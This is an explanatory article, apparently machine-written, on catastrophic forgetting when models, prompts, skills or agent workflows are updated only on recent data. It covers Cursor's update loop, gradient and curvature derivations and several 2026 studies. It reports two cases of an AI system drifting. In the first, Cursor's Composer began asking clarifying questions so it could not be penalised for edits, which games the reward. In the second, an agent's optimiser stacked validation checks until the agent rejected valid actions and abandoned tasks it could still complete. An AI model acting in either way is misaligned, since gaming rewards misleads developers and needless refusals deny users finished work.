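# How updating a model only on its newest data destroys earlier abilities

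## What a continually updated model optimises, and what it leaves out

A neural network, the kind of model behind current chatbots and coding assistants, stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, scores its errors as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. If developers later train the same network on different data, its performance on earlier tasks often drops because the new training changes weights that those tasks depended on. Researchers call a sudden, near-total drop catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

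The problem began in the laboratory, but it now matters in ordinary use because companies keep updating models that people already rely on, in at least one case several times a day. Developers compute each update from a *current buffer*, a batch of recent data, feedback or failures. An update is *myopic* if developers choose it only for its effect on the current buffer, without including earlier tasks in the objective or testing the model on them afterwards. *Structure* means anything that an update rewrites and later use depends on, which can be the weights, a prompt, a stored skill, a workflow or a rule that routes requests between models. One could describe the practice as myopic structural optimisation, though this is not an established term.

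The *competence boundary* of each model version separates the tasks it handles reliably from those it does not. An update can make a model reliable at some tasks and unreliable at others. The *historical boundary* is the record of earlier versions' competence boundaries, and without it developers cannot tell that the boundary has moved. *Forgetting* is a fall in performance on earlier tasks caused by a later update, whether the update erased the ability or the model stopped using it. *Stability* is the capacity to keep old abilities, and *plasticity* is the capacity to acquire new ones.

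### One update, step by step

Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, is a useful case because the company has published a fairly detailed account of its update cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates Composer, its own coding model, from the behaviour of its users. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. The editor took the name Grok Build at the end of November but kept its agent software (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

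At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the model's actions. Each round collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the version then in use.

Next, the company turns those responses into a reward, a number that is higher for behaviour it wants and lower for behaviour it doesn't. The Composer post gives no formula, but *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified one for Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance,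 so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. According to the company, the model it trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The third step changes the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor then checks the updated model for significant regressions using its evaluation suites, which include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, the company releases the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and starts collecting data again. The loop takes about five hours.

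Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. It reports that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, that users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and that latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. All three cover only the people who used the product during the test, so the model's performance in a programming language that few of them used would barely affect the results.

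Cursor's cycle is not fully myopic, since an update must pass a test before release. How much this release gate protects older abilities depends on what the test contains. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company regularly refreshes CursorBench to match how developers currently use the product. Tasks in the third version require changes to more than twice as many files and lines of code, on average, as those in earlier versions, and more of them involve running long commands, monitoring experiments and analysing data. The refresh keeps the benchmark hard and relevant, but it also makes the test follow current use, much as the reward does, so an older ability is protected only while some task that needs it stays in the set.

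The Composer post also describes a small case in which an established behaviour declined while the reward held up. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have dropped precipitously if this had continued. The company caught the drift through monitoring and changed the reward. The problem was the reward's design, and no old task was overwritten in the usual sense, but the episode shows that optimisation can erode a behaviour the objective doesn't protect.

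### The means of changing a model

Cursor trained Composer 2 using most of the standard kinds of training. In *continued pretraining*, a model keeps learning to predict the next token, as it did in its original training, but on a large new body of text. Cursor used mostly code. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, and Cursor did a short round of it on targeted coding tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Cursor had the model attempt each coding problem several times, updated all of its weights according to the quality of the solutions, and never trained on the same prompt twice.

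Many teams change far fewer numbers than a full update would by training a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA). The original weight matrix stays frozen, and the model adds to it the product of two thin, trained matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has only 64,000.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. Suppose a model's old version gives two answers probabilities of 50% each, and its new version gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence of new from old is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Developers often add this divergence to a training objective as a penalty, to keep a model's outputs close to those of a *reference version*, the fixed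 earlier version they compare a candidate against.

The *harness* is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the prompts, tools, memory, skills and control code. Cursor trains Composer in the same harness that its customers use, with equivalent tools, so that training conditions match those in service. A developer can also rewrite the harness without changing the model's weights.

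### Two objectives

We can express the difference between a myopic update and one that takes account of the past using two measures of error. Let R be the structure being revised. Let L_now(R) be its average error on the current buffer, and let L_old(R), the *old-task loss*, be its average error on the tasks that earlier versions were trained or relied on to do.

Myopic update: choose R to minimise L_now(R)

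Update that counts the past: choose R to minimise L_now(R) + λ · L_old(R)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the past gets. When λ = 0, the second line becomes the first. A team that runs a myopic update has therefore given the model's old abilities zero weight, even if nobody discussed it.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same comparison in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*. Their old-task loss is a weighted average over all earlier stages, so somebody has to decide how much each stage counts. Forgetting occurs when an update raises that average. The objective they optimise replaces the old-task loss with a penalty for departing from the previous structure. This penalty helps only to the extent that it is large for changes that would hurt old tasks. The structure, R, can be a workflow, a library of skills, a set of weights or a memory store, and the argument applies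 to all of them.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w. Its loss on the current buffer is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and its loss on the old tasks is w², which is lowest at w = 0. Minimising (w − 1)² + λw², where λ sets how much the old tasks count, trades off the two losses and gives w = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Chosen w | Loss on current buffer | Old-task loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
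| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The first row is the myopic update, which has a perfect score on the new data and the worst old-task loss in the table. In the second row, loss on the current buffer is 0.04 higher, but loss on the old tasks is 0.36 lower. The current loss rises so little because it is nearly flat around its minimum. By the last row, the model has hardly learned anything new. The whole column shows a trade-off between stability and plasticity, so the correct value of λ depends on how much someone decides the old tasks are worth.

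The two demands conflict outright in the example, but they need not in real tasks. A large network has many weights, and some settings of them may serve both old and new tasks well. Yu and colleagues point out that interference may be weak, or the new training even beneficial, when the two sets of tasks draw on overlapping abilities. But the myopic objective ranks a solution that serves both equally with one that serves only the new data, provided that they score the same on the current buffer. If the old abilities survive, it is by luck or because of some feature of the training method.

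### Why teams do not retrain on everything

Developers could in principle train a new model from scratch each time on all the old and new data together, so that the order of training could not favour the newest batch. The most obvious reason they rarely do so is cost. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that its successor started from the same checkpoint. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Some of that increase is due to the model's greater size, but few teams could consider training from scratch for a routine update, let alone every five hours. A team that builds on another developer's published weights also does not usually have the data used to train them.

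Some data also become outdated when the model changes. The reinforcement-learning method behind Tab correctly estimates how to improve a model only if that same model produced the actions in the data, a condition called *on-policy*. Jackson and colleagues explain in the Tab post that once the weights change, the existing samples come from the previous version, so the team has to deploy the new one to collect fresh samples, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Excluding old data is therefore statistically sound, but it leaves only the current buffer for training.

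Training speed also matters. *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) studies models that learn from an endless stream and see each example once. If training runs slower than the stream, the model has to skip data. Most techniques against forgetting slow training down, including replay, which mixes examples of earlier data into the new training. Replay also needs constant access to stored examples, which network faults and privacy rules can prevent.

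Another reason is that some teams do not want to recover every lost ability. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor described the aim as giving all of the model's limited storage to one task, software engineering inside Cursor. If the model became worse at writing verse, that would be forgetting by the definition above, but the company would have no reason to mind. Forgetting becomes a problem when an update removes an ability that users still depend on and nobody chose to give up.

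### From small networks to agents

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first clearly demonstrated this forgetting in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the first set right. Two sums, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, were in both sets, but the network got worse at even these at the start of the new training.

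In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its recall of the old pairs collapsed. The network learned both lists when trained on them together, so the collapse came from training on them in sequence, not from a lack of capacity.

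Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 across networks of several types and sizes. Both papers traced the problem to the single set of shared weights that also lets these networks generalise. Researchers had known that new learning disturbs old learning, but McCloskey and Cohen observed that many had described the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

Two other early results are relevant to present-day models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned old associations very quickly after apparently losing them. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that an ability has gone from the weights, although French notes that later work found more severe loss in some cases. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resembled what the network had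 already learned. Modern language models begin with pretraining on an enormous scale, which gave reason to hope that the problem would fade by itself.

Catastrophic forgetting persisted in the deep networks that followed. *Continual learning* means learning step by step from a stream whose contents change over time. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) dates the field's rapid growth from a 2013 demonstration that deep networks still forget catastrophically. Wang and colleagues found a large performance gap in their image-recognition experiments even when they started from a pretrained model. Their classifier recognised cars with a precision of 0.95 until trucks arrived in the fifth batch of classes, when precision dropped to nearly zero and the model labelled cars as trucks. They argue that the model had focused narrowly on the current task, which they call "myopia",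 and had never learned features good enough to tell a car from a truck. Their term refers to the features a model learns, whereas a myopic update is defined by what its developers optimise and test.

Developers now take one broadly capable language model and train it again for each new purpose, which puts a very large number of earlier abilities at risk each time. The problem extends to agents, because an agent that rewrites its workflow after a failure, or replaces an old skill with a new one, is also fitting a shared structure to its latest experience. Yu and colleagues tested agents that revise their workflows, skills, weights and memories, and found losses on earlier tasks with all four kinds of revision.

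## How training on new data overwrites older abilities

Each small weight change that improves the score on the current buffer also raises or lowers the loss on old tasks. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for a single step.

### The side effect of one step

At each step, the training program computes the *gradient*, g, of the loss on the current buffer. Each weight has an entry in g, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The program then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, from w to w − ηg, where the *learning rate* η (eta) sets how far they move.

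Let g_old be the gradient of the old-task loss at the same weights. Let H be the curvature of the old-task loss, a matrix that records how quickly its slope changes in each direction. For a short step, a standard approximation (a second-order Taylor expansion) gives

change in L_old ≈ −η · g_oldᵀg + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

In the slope term, −η · g_oldᵀg, the product g_oldᵀg is computed by multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the sum is positive and the new training also improves the old tasks. If they point in opposing directions, the sum is negative and the old-task loss rises. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls these two cases transfer and interference, and proposes training networks so that gradients from different examples point in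 similar directions more often.

Suppose that earlier training ran until the old-task loss stopped falling. The weights are then at a minimum of that loss, where g_old is zero, so the slope term disappears and only the curvature term remains:

change in L_old ≈ (η²/2) · gᵀHg

This cannot be negative because, to this approximation, any step away from a minimum either raises the old-task loss or leaves it unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove this result and point out that the damage depends on an update's direction as well as its size. A step along a steep direction of the old-task loss can do much more damage than an equally long step along a flat one. Their proof requires the loss to vary smoothly with the structure being updated, as it does with weights, so the formula is only an analogy for a rewritten prompt or workflow.

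A myopic update uses only g. The current buffer contains no information about g_old or H except where old and new tasks overlap, so nothing in the calculation steers the weights away from the steep directions.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and these two losses:

Old-task loss: ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

New loss: ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

The old-task loss is a hundred times more sensitive to a than to b, since its curvature is 10 along a and 0.1 along b. The loss on the new data is lowest when both weights are 1. The model starts at (0, 0), where the old-task loss is zero and the new gradient is (−1, −1), so gᵀHg = 10 + 0.1 = 10.1. With η = 0.1, one step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1) and raises the old-task loss by 0.005 × 10.1 = 0.0505. Almost all of this rise comes from a, although both weights moved by the same amount.

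The next step is shorter but does more damage. At (0.1, 0.1), the old-task loss has a gradient of (1, 0.01), which opposes the new-task gradient of (−0.9, −0.9). The slope term now adds 0.091 and the curvature term adds 0.041, so the old-task loss rises by 0.132, more than two and a half times the increase from the first step. A small increase in old-task loss at the start of a run is therefore a poor predictor of later increases.

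| Stage | Weights (a, b) | New loss | Old-task loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| After one step | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.0505 |
| Full optimisation on the new data | (1, 1) | 0 | 5.05 |
| Minimum of the two losses added together | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.417 | 0.083 |

Optimising fully on the new data gives a perfect score on that data and an old-task loss of 5.05. Minimising the sum of the old-task and new-task losses moves *b* most of the way to 1 and barely changes *a*.

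Stopping the myopic run early doesn't protect the old task as well as the joint objective does, because it limits how far the weights move without changing their direction. The run moves along the diagonal and reaches a new-task loss of 0.417 when both weights are at about 0.354. The old-task loss there is 0.63, more than seven times the 0.083 that the joint objective achieves with the same new-task loss.

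### How well the formula describes real training

A real run takes many steps, and the weights may move too far in total for a local approximation. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the curvature term to whole fine-tuning runs. They estimated forgetting as half the squared distance the weights travel times the curvature along their path. To test this, they fine-tuned language models of 60 million parameters on computer code and measured the rise in loss on the original pretraining text. The estimate was usually too high, so it served as a rough upper bound. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, and looser at higher rates and in models pretrained on more data.

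Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature directly. They pretrained some models with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after small disturbances. In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 without SAM, at the same level of performance on code. They also used SAM for a late stage of training OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. This model was slightly weaker before fine-tuning, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2, but its score fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. SAM had no such benefit when the model was fine-tuned on a music dataset. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation would be that curvature contributes to forgetting, though SAM may have changed the models in other ways too.

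Predicting the loss of a particular fact is harder. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with low-rank adapters. For each fact, they tracked the gap between the log-probability of the right answer and that of the strongest wrong one. They changed the weights slightly, measured the response, and used the results to build a linear model whose predictions of changes in this gap had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual changes. But five predictions about forgetting that they derived from the linear model and fixed in advance failed. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, losing a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the linear model.

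Su and Zhang could still certify about 24% of the eligible facts as safe, using one of their rules based on the linear model. The trained model forgot none of these facts in 34,256 checks, each covering one fact in one training run. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a more common method, the responses stopped scaling in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps. A team can therefore use the formula to understand why an update does harm, but it still has to test the finished model to measure that harm.

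*RL's Razor* (2025) compared the direction of each training step with the direction that raises the loss on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images that served as the old task. The steps that most changed the model's outputs on the new task, as measured by KL divergence, also tended to point most strongly towards higher loss on the old one. This is a correlation in a small experiment, but it is what we would expect from the slope term.

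### Spare capacity

Unlike the two-weight model, a large network may have room for both old and new abilities. Even if it does, its training may not make it use that room.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes of forgetting. They trained a 2-million-parameter language model in turn on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When they instead had the model generate samples before each new task and mixed these into the training data, it kept all four abilities. The model evidently had enough capacity for all four, so its accuracy collapsed because the training objective left out the old tasks.

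Other models in their study did run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of mixed English and Spanish text, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. They compared it with a model trained on the same mixture but with only 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio when developers want the best model for a given amount of compute. The team then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes in their earlier outputs. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by losing some of its English.

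To separate the effects of size and training length, they ran two further comparisons:

- They kept the size at 6 million parameters and varied the amount of pretraining. Models that had trained for longer forgot more.
- They varied the size but trained every model to the same pretraining loss. Larger models forgot less.

With a weak penalty for changing earlier outputs, every model reached the target loss on the new language, but with severe forgetting. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data. One would expect this if no available setting of the weights worked well for both languages.

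Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. The one experiment at the billion-parameter scale tested replay and did not vary capacity. Marek and colleagues also used model size and pretraining loss as stand-ins for stored information, rather than measuring it directly. They note that some developers now train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so saturation could matter in products people use, but their experiments don't establish that it does.

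The curvature results fit this account. Watts and colleagues found that as pretraining went on, the loss became steeper along the fine-tuning direction and ordinary models became more fragile. A saturated network may have few flat directions left, so the two explanations would describe the same thing, but neither study tests this. In theory, a long series of updates makes the problem worse. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (Hahn and Raghavan, 2026) cites a theorem that a fixed-size network becomes less able to represent its tasks as different new ones accumulate, and proposes changing the network's architecture as it learns.

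The evidence on whether larger models forget less is contradictory. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with half a billion. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead reports worse forgetting in larger models. *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most of the abilities it measured.

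These results need not contradict those of Marek and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes at equal pretraining loss. Released models of different sizes rarely have the same loss, and larger ones usually start with more ability to lose. But a team cannot assume that an update is safe just because its model is large.

### The learning rate

By the formula, halving η cuts the damage of the first step to a quarter. In the two-weight example, however, it doesn't reduce the final damage if training continues to the end, because the weights still follow the same diagonal to (1, 1), only more slowly.

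Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting in real networks, up to a point. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models at several learning rates until each reached the same loss on English text. They then fine-tuned the models at several rates until each reached that loss on Spanish. Forgetting was lowest with a high rate in pretraining and a low rate in fine-tuning. Below a certain fine-tuning rate, training followed nearly the same course whatever the rate, so halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Reducing forgetting with a lower rate therefore takes more computing time. Replay avoided much of this extra time because it allowed a high rate without the forgetting that usually comes with it.

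The high learning rate in pretraining helps for a different reason. Watts and colleagues found that higher pretraining rates reduced the curvature of the loss during later fine-tuning. The rate that led to the least forgetting after fine-tuning was higher than the rate that produced the best model before it. A developer who chooses a base model only by its score before fine-tuning may therefore pick one that forgets more.

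Whether low-rank adapters protect old abilities better than full fine-tuning, as is commonly believed, also depends on the learning rate. An adapter has far fewer numbers to train, but changing them can still move the model in a harmful direction. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the two methods across a range of rates, using GPT-2-small and Llama-2-7B. For every adapter checkpoint in the GPT-2 experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in Llama-2-7B. They explain that earlier work favouring adapters had compared the methods only at the best rate for the new task, where full fine-tuning does forget more. In an experiment by Marek and colleagues with a 205-million-parameter model, an adapter learned less than full fine-tuning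 and forgot more.

Liu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning caused the least forgetting when it used the same optimiser as pretraining. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They pretrained GPT-2 models with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, and in both cases fine-tuning with the same optimiser gave the better trade-off. At 7 billion parameters, they could test only a model pretrained with AdamW because no suitable open model pretrained with Muon existed.

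### Old gradients in the optimiser's memory

The derivation above assumes that each step uses only the current gradient. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant such as AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and moves the weights according to that average. With typical settings, the current gradient makes up a tenth of the average, and earlier gradients make up the rest. A gradient from ten steps ago still has about 35% of its original influence, even though the weights have changed since it was computed.

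In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) studied how this memory affects an old task. They trained three small language models, with 135 million, 410 million and about 600 million parameters, to label the sentiment of film reviews. They then trained the models for 128 updates to label news articles by topic. Each answer was a single token.

The loss on the old task can be split into two parts. *Confusion* is the model's difficulty in choosing among the old answers. *Leakage* is the loss from giving probability to tokens outside that set. Suppose a model first gives the correct label a probability of 60% and the other label 30%. After the update, it gives them 10% and 2%. Confusion has fallen, because the correct label now has 83% of their combined probability instead of 67%. But leakage has risen, because 88% of the probability now goes to tokens that are neither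 label.

In the experiments, leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In three runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on the old task dropped to zero when the model could choose any token, but was between 63% and 81% when it could choose only from the old labels.

Ruscio and colleagues then recomputed every update in 13 of the runs to see how much of the leakage came from the current gradient and how much from the stored ones. In all 13, the stored gradients together raised leakage and the current gradients lowered it. In one run of the largest model, stored gradients added 11.2 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and current gradients removed 2.7, for a net rise of 8.5. The measured rise was 10.5 nats, and the difference came mainly from effects that a linear approximation misses.

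The harm came mostly from older gradients of the new task. In one Pythia run, gradients from 5 to 16 updates earlier added 3.4 nats and those from at least 17 updates earlier added 1.8, while the four most recent removed 0.6. What remained in the optimiser from training on the old task contributed only 0.02, so clearing the optimiser once, at the start of the new task, would have removed almost none of the damage.

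Among the updates that Ruscio and colleagues sampled from the two smaller models, 19 raised the old-task loss sharply and passed their numerical checks. The slope term accounted for most of the rise in 17 of these, and curvature made the other two substantially worse. The second step of the two-weight example shows the same pattern, because the slope term dominates once the weights have left the old minimum.

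To test for a causal effect, they cleared the running average partway through the new task and rescaled the next step to its original length. The immediate effect varied between runs. In one, keeping the running average raised the old-task loss by 0.080 nats while clearing it lowered the loss by 0.036, but in another, keeping it was better. After 32 more updates, the mean old-task loss was lower with clearing in all six Adam runs they tested.

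The practical benefit is less certain. In Pythia, clearing the memory reduced the final old-task loss by an average of 0.127 nats. But when Ruscio and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task, clearing the memory reduced old-task loss by only 0.026 nats at one level and slightly increased it at another. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning less of the new task. The experiments show that stored gradients affect forgetting in small models with one-token answers, but not how much they matter when a large model writes long answers.

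The leakage results also raise the question of how much an update erases. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examined this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. The experimenters then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some of its rules removed. In these models, behaviour changed quickly, but the internal information that had supported the old behaviour deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

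### When the old case becomes rare

A model can also lose an ability even when examples of it still appear in the current training data, if those examples are rare enough.

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, tested this with small networks trained by reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, the network received a signal with one of two values. After a series of unrelated inputs, it had to choose the action that matched the signal. The signal was no longer in its input, so the network could succeed reliably only by remembering it.

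Galozy scored how much the network's final choice depended on the signal. The score runs from 0, when the network behaves identically after both values of the signal, to 2, when it behaves completely differently. In the first stage, both values were equally common, and training continued until the score was above 1.9. In the second stage, one value was much more common than the other. When it made up 98% of episodes, the networks still used the signal but relied on it much less, and the score fell to an average of 1.37 over ten runs. With two possible actions, the signal now shifted the probability of each action by about 68 percentage points, down from at least 95.

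Despite the damage, the reward stayed near its maximum as long as the common value dominated. A network that ignores the signal and always chooses the common action is right in 98% of episodes, so remembering the signal improves the final choice in only 2%. The damage became visible only when Galozy tested the networks with the proportions reversed.

The second stage differed from the first in other ways, including a smaller reward for the final choice. Those differences alone cannot explain the decline, because the score was still 1.94 after the same second stage with a 60/40 split. The score fell to 1.85 when the common value made up 90% of episodes and to 1.74 at 95%, so most of the decline came at the most extreme imbalances.

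Galozy also proves a condition under which this erosion must occur. Suppose that training on the common case alone pushes the network towards ignoring the signal with a strength of at least k, and that the gradient from the rare case has a length of at most L. The network's dependence on the signal then falls if the rare case makes up less than k/(k + L) of the data. With k = 1 and L = 9, for example, the threshold is 10%. The result holds only for a sufficiently small step from the current weights, and it requires the common case to push against using the signal, which may not happen in every task. In the 98% experiment, Galozy measured the combined push from both cases and found that it was towards ignoring the signal throughout the erosion.

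Making the network larger did not help. With 32, 64 and 128 hidden units, the final scores were 1.35, 1.42 and 1.27, and the largest network varied most from run to run. The first stage had shown that a network of any of these sizes could do both cases, so the cause was the weight the objective gave each case. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the task has only two cases, so the experiment does not show how rare a case must be before a large model would begin to lose the ability to do it, or whether pretraining would protect that ability.

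## The same loss in prompts, skills and workflows

An agent can lose an old ability even when its model's weights stay fixed. The model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives and the tools it can call, and the harness supplies both. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one coding harness on three benchmarks. One gives the model the full conversation in chronological order. The other shortens older tool results as the context fills up and responds when the work stalls or repeats itself. This difference alone changed how many tasks the agent completed.

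*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning in an agent as an update to its harness, its weights or both. Forgetting can likewise occur in either or both. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call it "harness-level forgetting" when a harness edit turns an earlier correct answer, valid tool call or successful series of actions into a failure while the model stays frozen.

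### How failures rewrite a harness

*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that many agents now use to revise their harnesses. The agent attempts a task using its playbook, a structured set of written rules. If it fails, a language model called the reflector reads the record of the attempt and writes a diagnosis. Another model call, the mutator, then adds, rewrites or deletes rules in response, and the agent uses the new playbook for its next task.

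In the simplest version, the mutator makes each edit in response to one failed attempt and has no memory of earlier edits, so the current buffer contains only that failure. It has evidence that a rule failed in one case, but none about the cases where the rule worked. A rule that prevents a mistake is especially easy to delete, because the mistake it prevents never appears in the record.

The reflector works roughly like a gradient, turning experience into a direction for change. But Vassilyev and colleagues point out that a diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a gradient cannot. A short edit can also have a large effect, because changing one word of a rule can alter the agent's behaviour on every task that uses it.

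### Edits that break older uses

Agents often store instructions that they load only when a task meets some condition. Suppose a customer-service agent loads its refund procedure whenever a message mentions money. It loads the procedure during a conversation about gift cards and makes a mistake, so the optimiser narrows the trigger to messages that contain the word "refund". This fixes the mistake, but when a customer writes "you charged me twice", the agent no longer loads the procedure, even though it is still stored and unchanged.

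Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a real trigger with this defect while building *SEAGym*, an environment for testing agents that revise their own harnesses. One agent had a stricter workflow for quantitative questions, which it recognised by a fixed pattern of labels for the question, the answer and the confidence level. Some questions that asked for a direction or a count did not fit the pattern, so the agent did not reliably receive the workflow. A later update widened the trigger. Whether or not an earlier edit had narrowed it, the effect was the same as in the refund example, where the agent had a useful instruction but did not load it.

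An agent with limited storage can also delete the instruction altogether. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues gave an agent room for 30 skills, each a short written procedure such as dividing a polygon into triangles and adding up their areas. The agent retrieved the five most relevant skills during training. At regular intervals, another model studied recent failures and wrote up to three new skills. Once the store was full, the agent deleted the skills it had used least.

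This deletion rule works well if future tasks resemble recent ones. But when the problems changed from geometry to number theory, the agent rarely used its geometry skills and steadily used its number-theory skills. The geometry skills were as good as before, but they fell in the ranking and the agent eventually deleted some. At three new skills per cycle, ten cycles would be enough to replace the whole store. New skills can also do harm before the agent deletes anything, by displacing older skills from the five it retrieves.

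According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an agent that overwrites a whole paragraph of memory can lose other facts in it, and storing each fact separately avoids this.

Added checks cause a different kind of loss. When Yu and colleagues let an optimiser rewrite a workflow after each round of failures, it kept inserting validation steps. Each step was reasonable, because one malformed intermediate result can ruin the rest of a long task, but together they began to reject valid actions that were slightly unusual in form. The agent then fell back on a cautious default or ended a task it could still have completed.

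Small error rates compound. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 2% of valid actions, independently of the others, and one rejection ends the task. A task of five valid actions with one check per action passes every check with probability 0.98⁵, about 90%. With four checks per action, the probability falls to 0.98²⁰, about 67%. A developer who tests each new check separately sees only a 2% error rate and may well accept all four. Simple tasks benefit least from the added checks because they contain fewer mistakes to catch.

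### Four kinds of update compared

In each of their four experiments, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary updating with a version that discourages changes to whatever had supported earlier tasks.

For workflows, Yu and colleagues used τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A language model sorted the tasks into simple and complex ones and dropped those in between. The complex tasks required 5.28 tool calls on average, and the simple ones 2.47. They first built a workflow on the simple tasks, then made two copies and let an optimiser revise each for up to three rounds, using that copy's failures on a fifth of the complex tasks. For the constrained copy, the optimiser also received a summary of the original workflow's objectives, output requirements and ways of avoiding failure.

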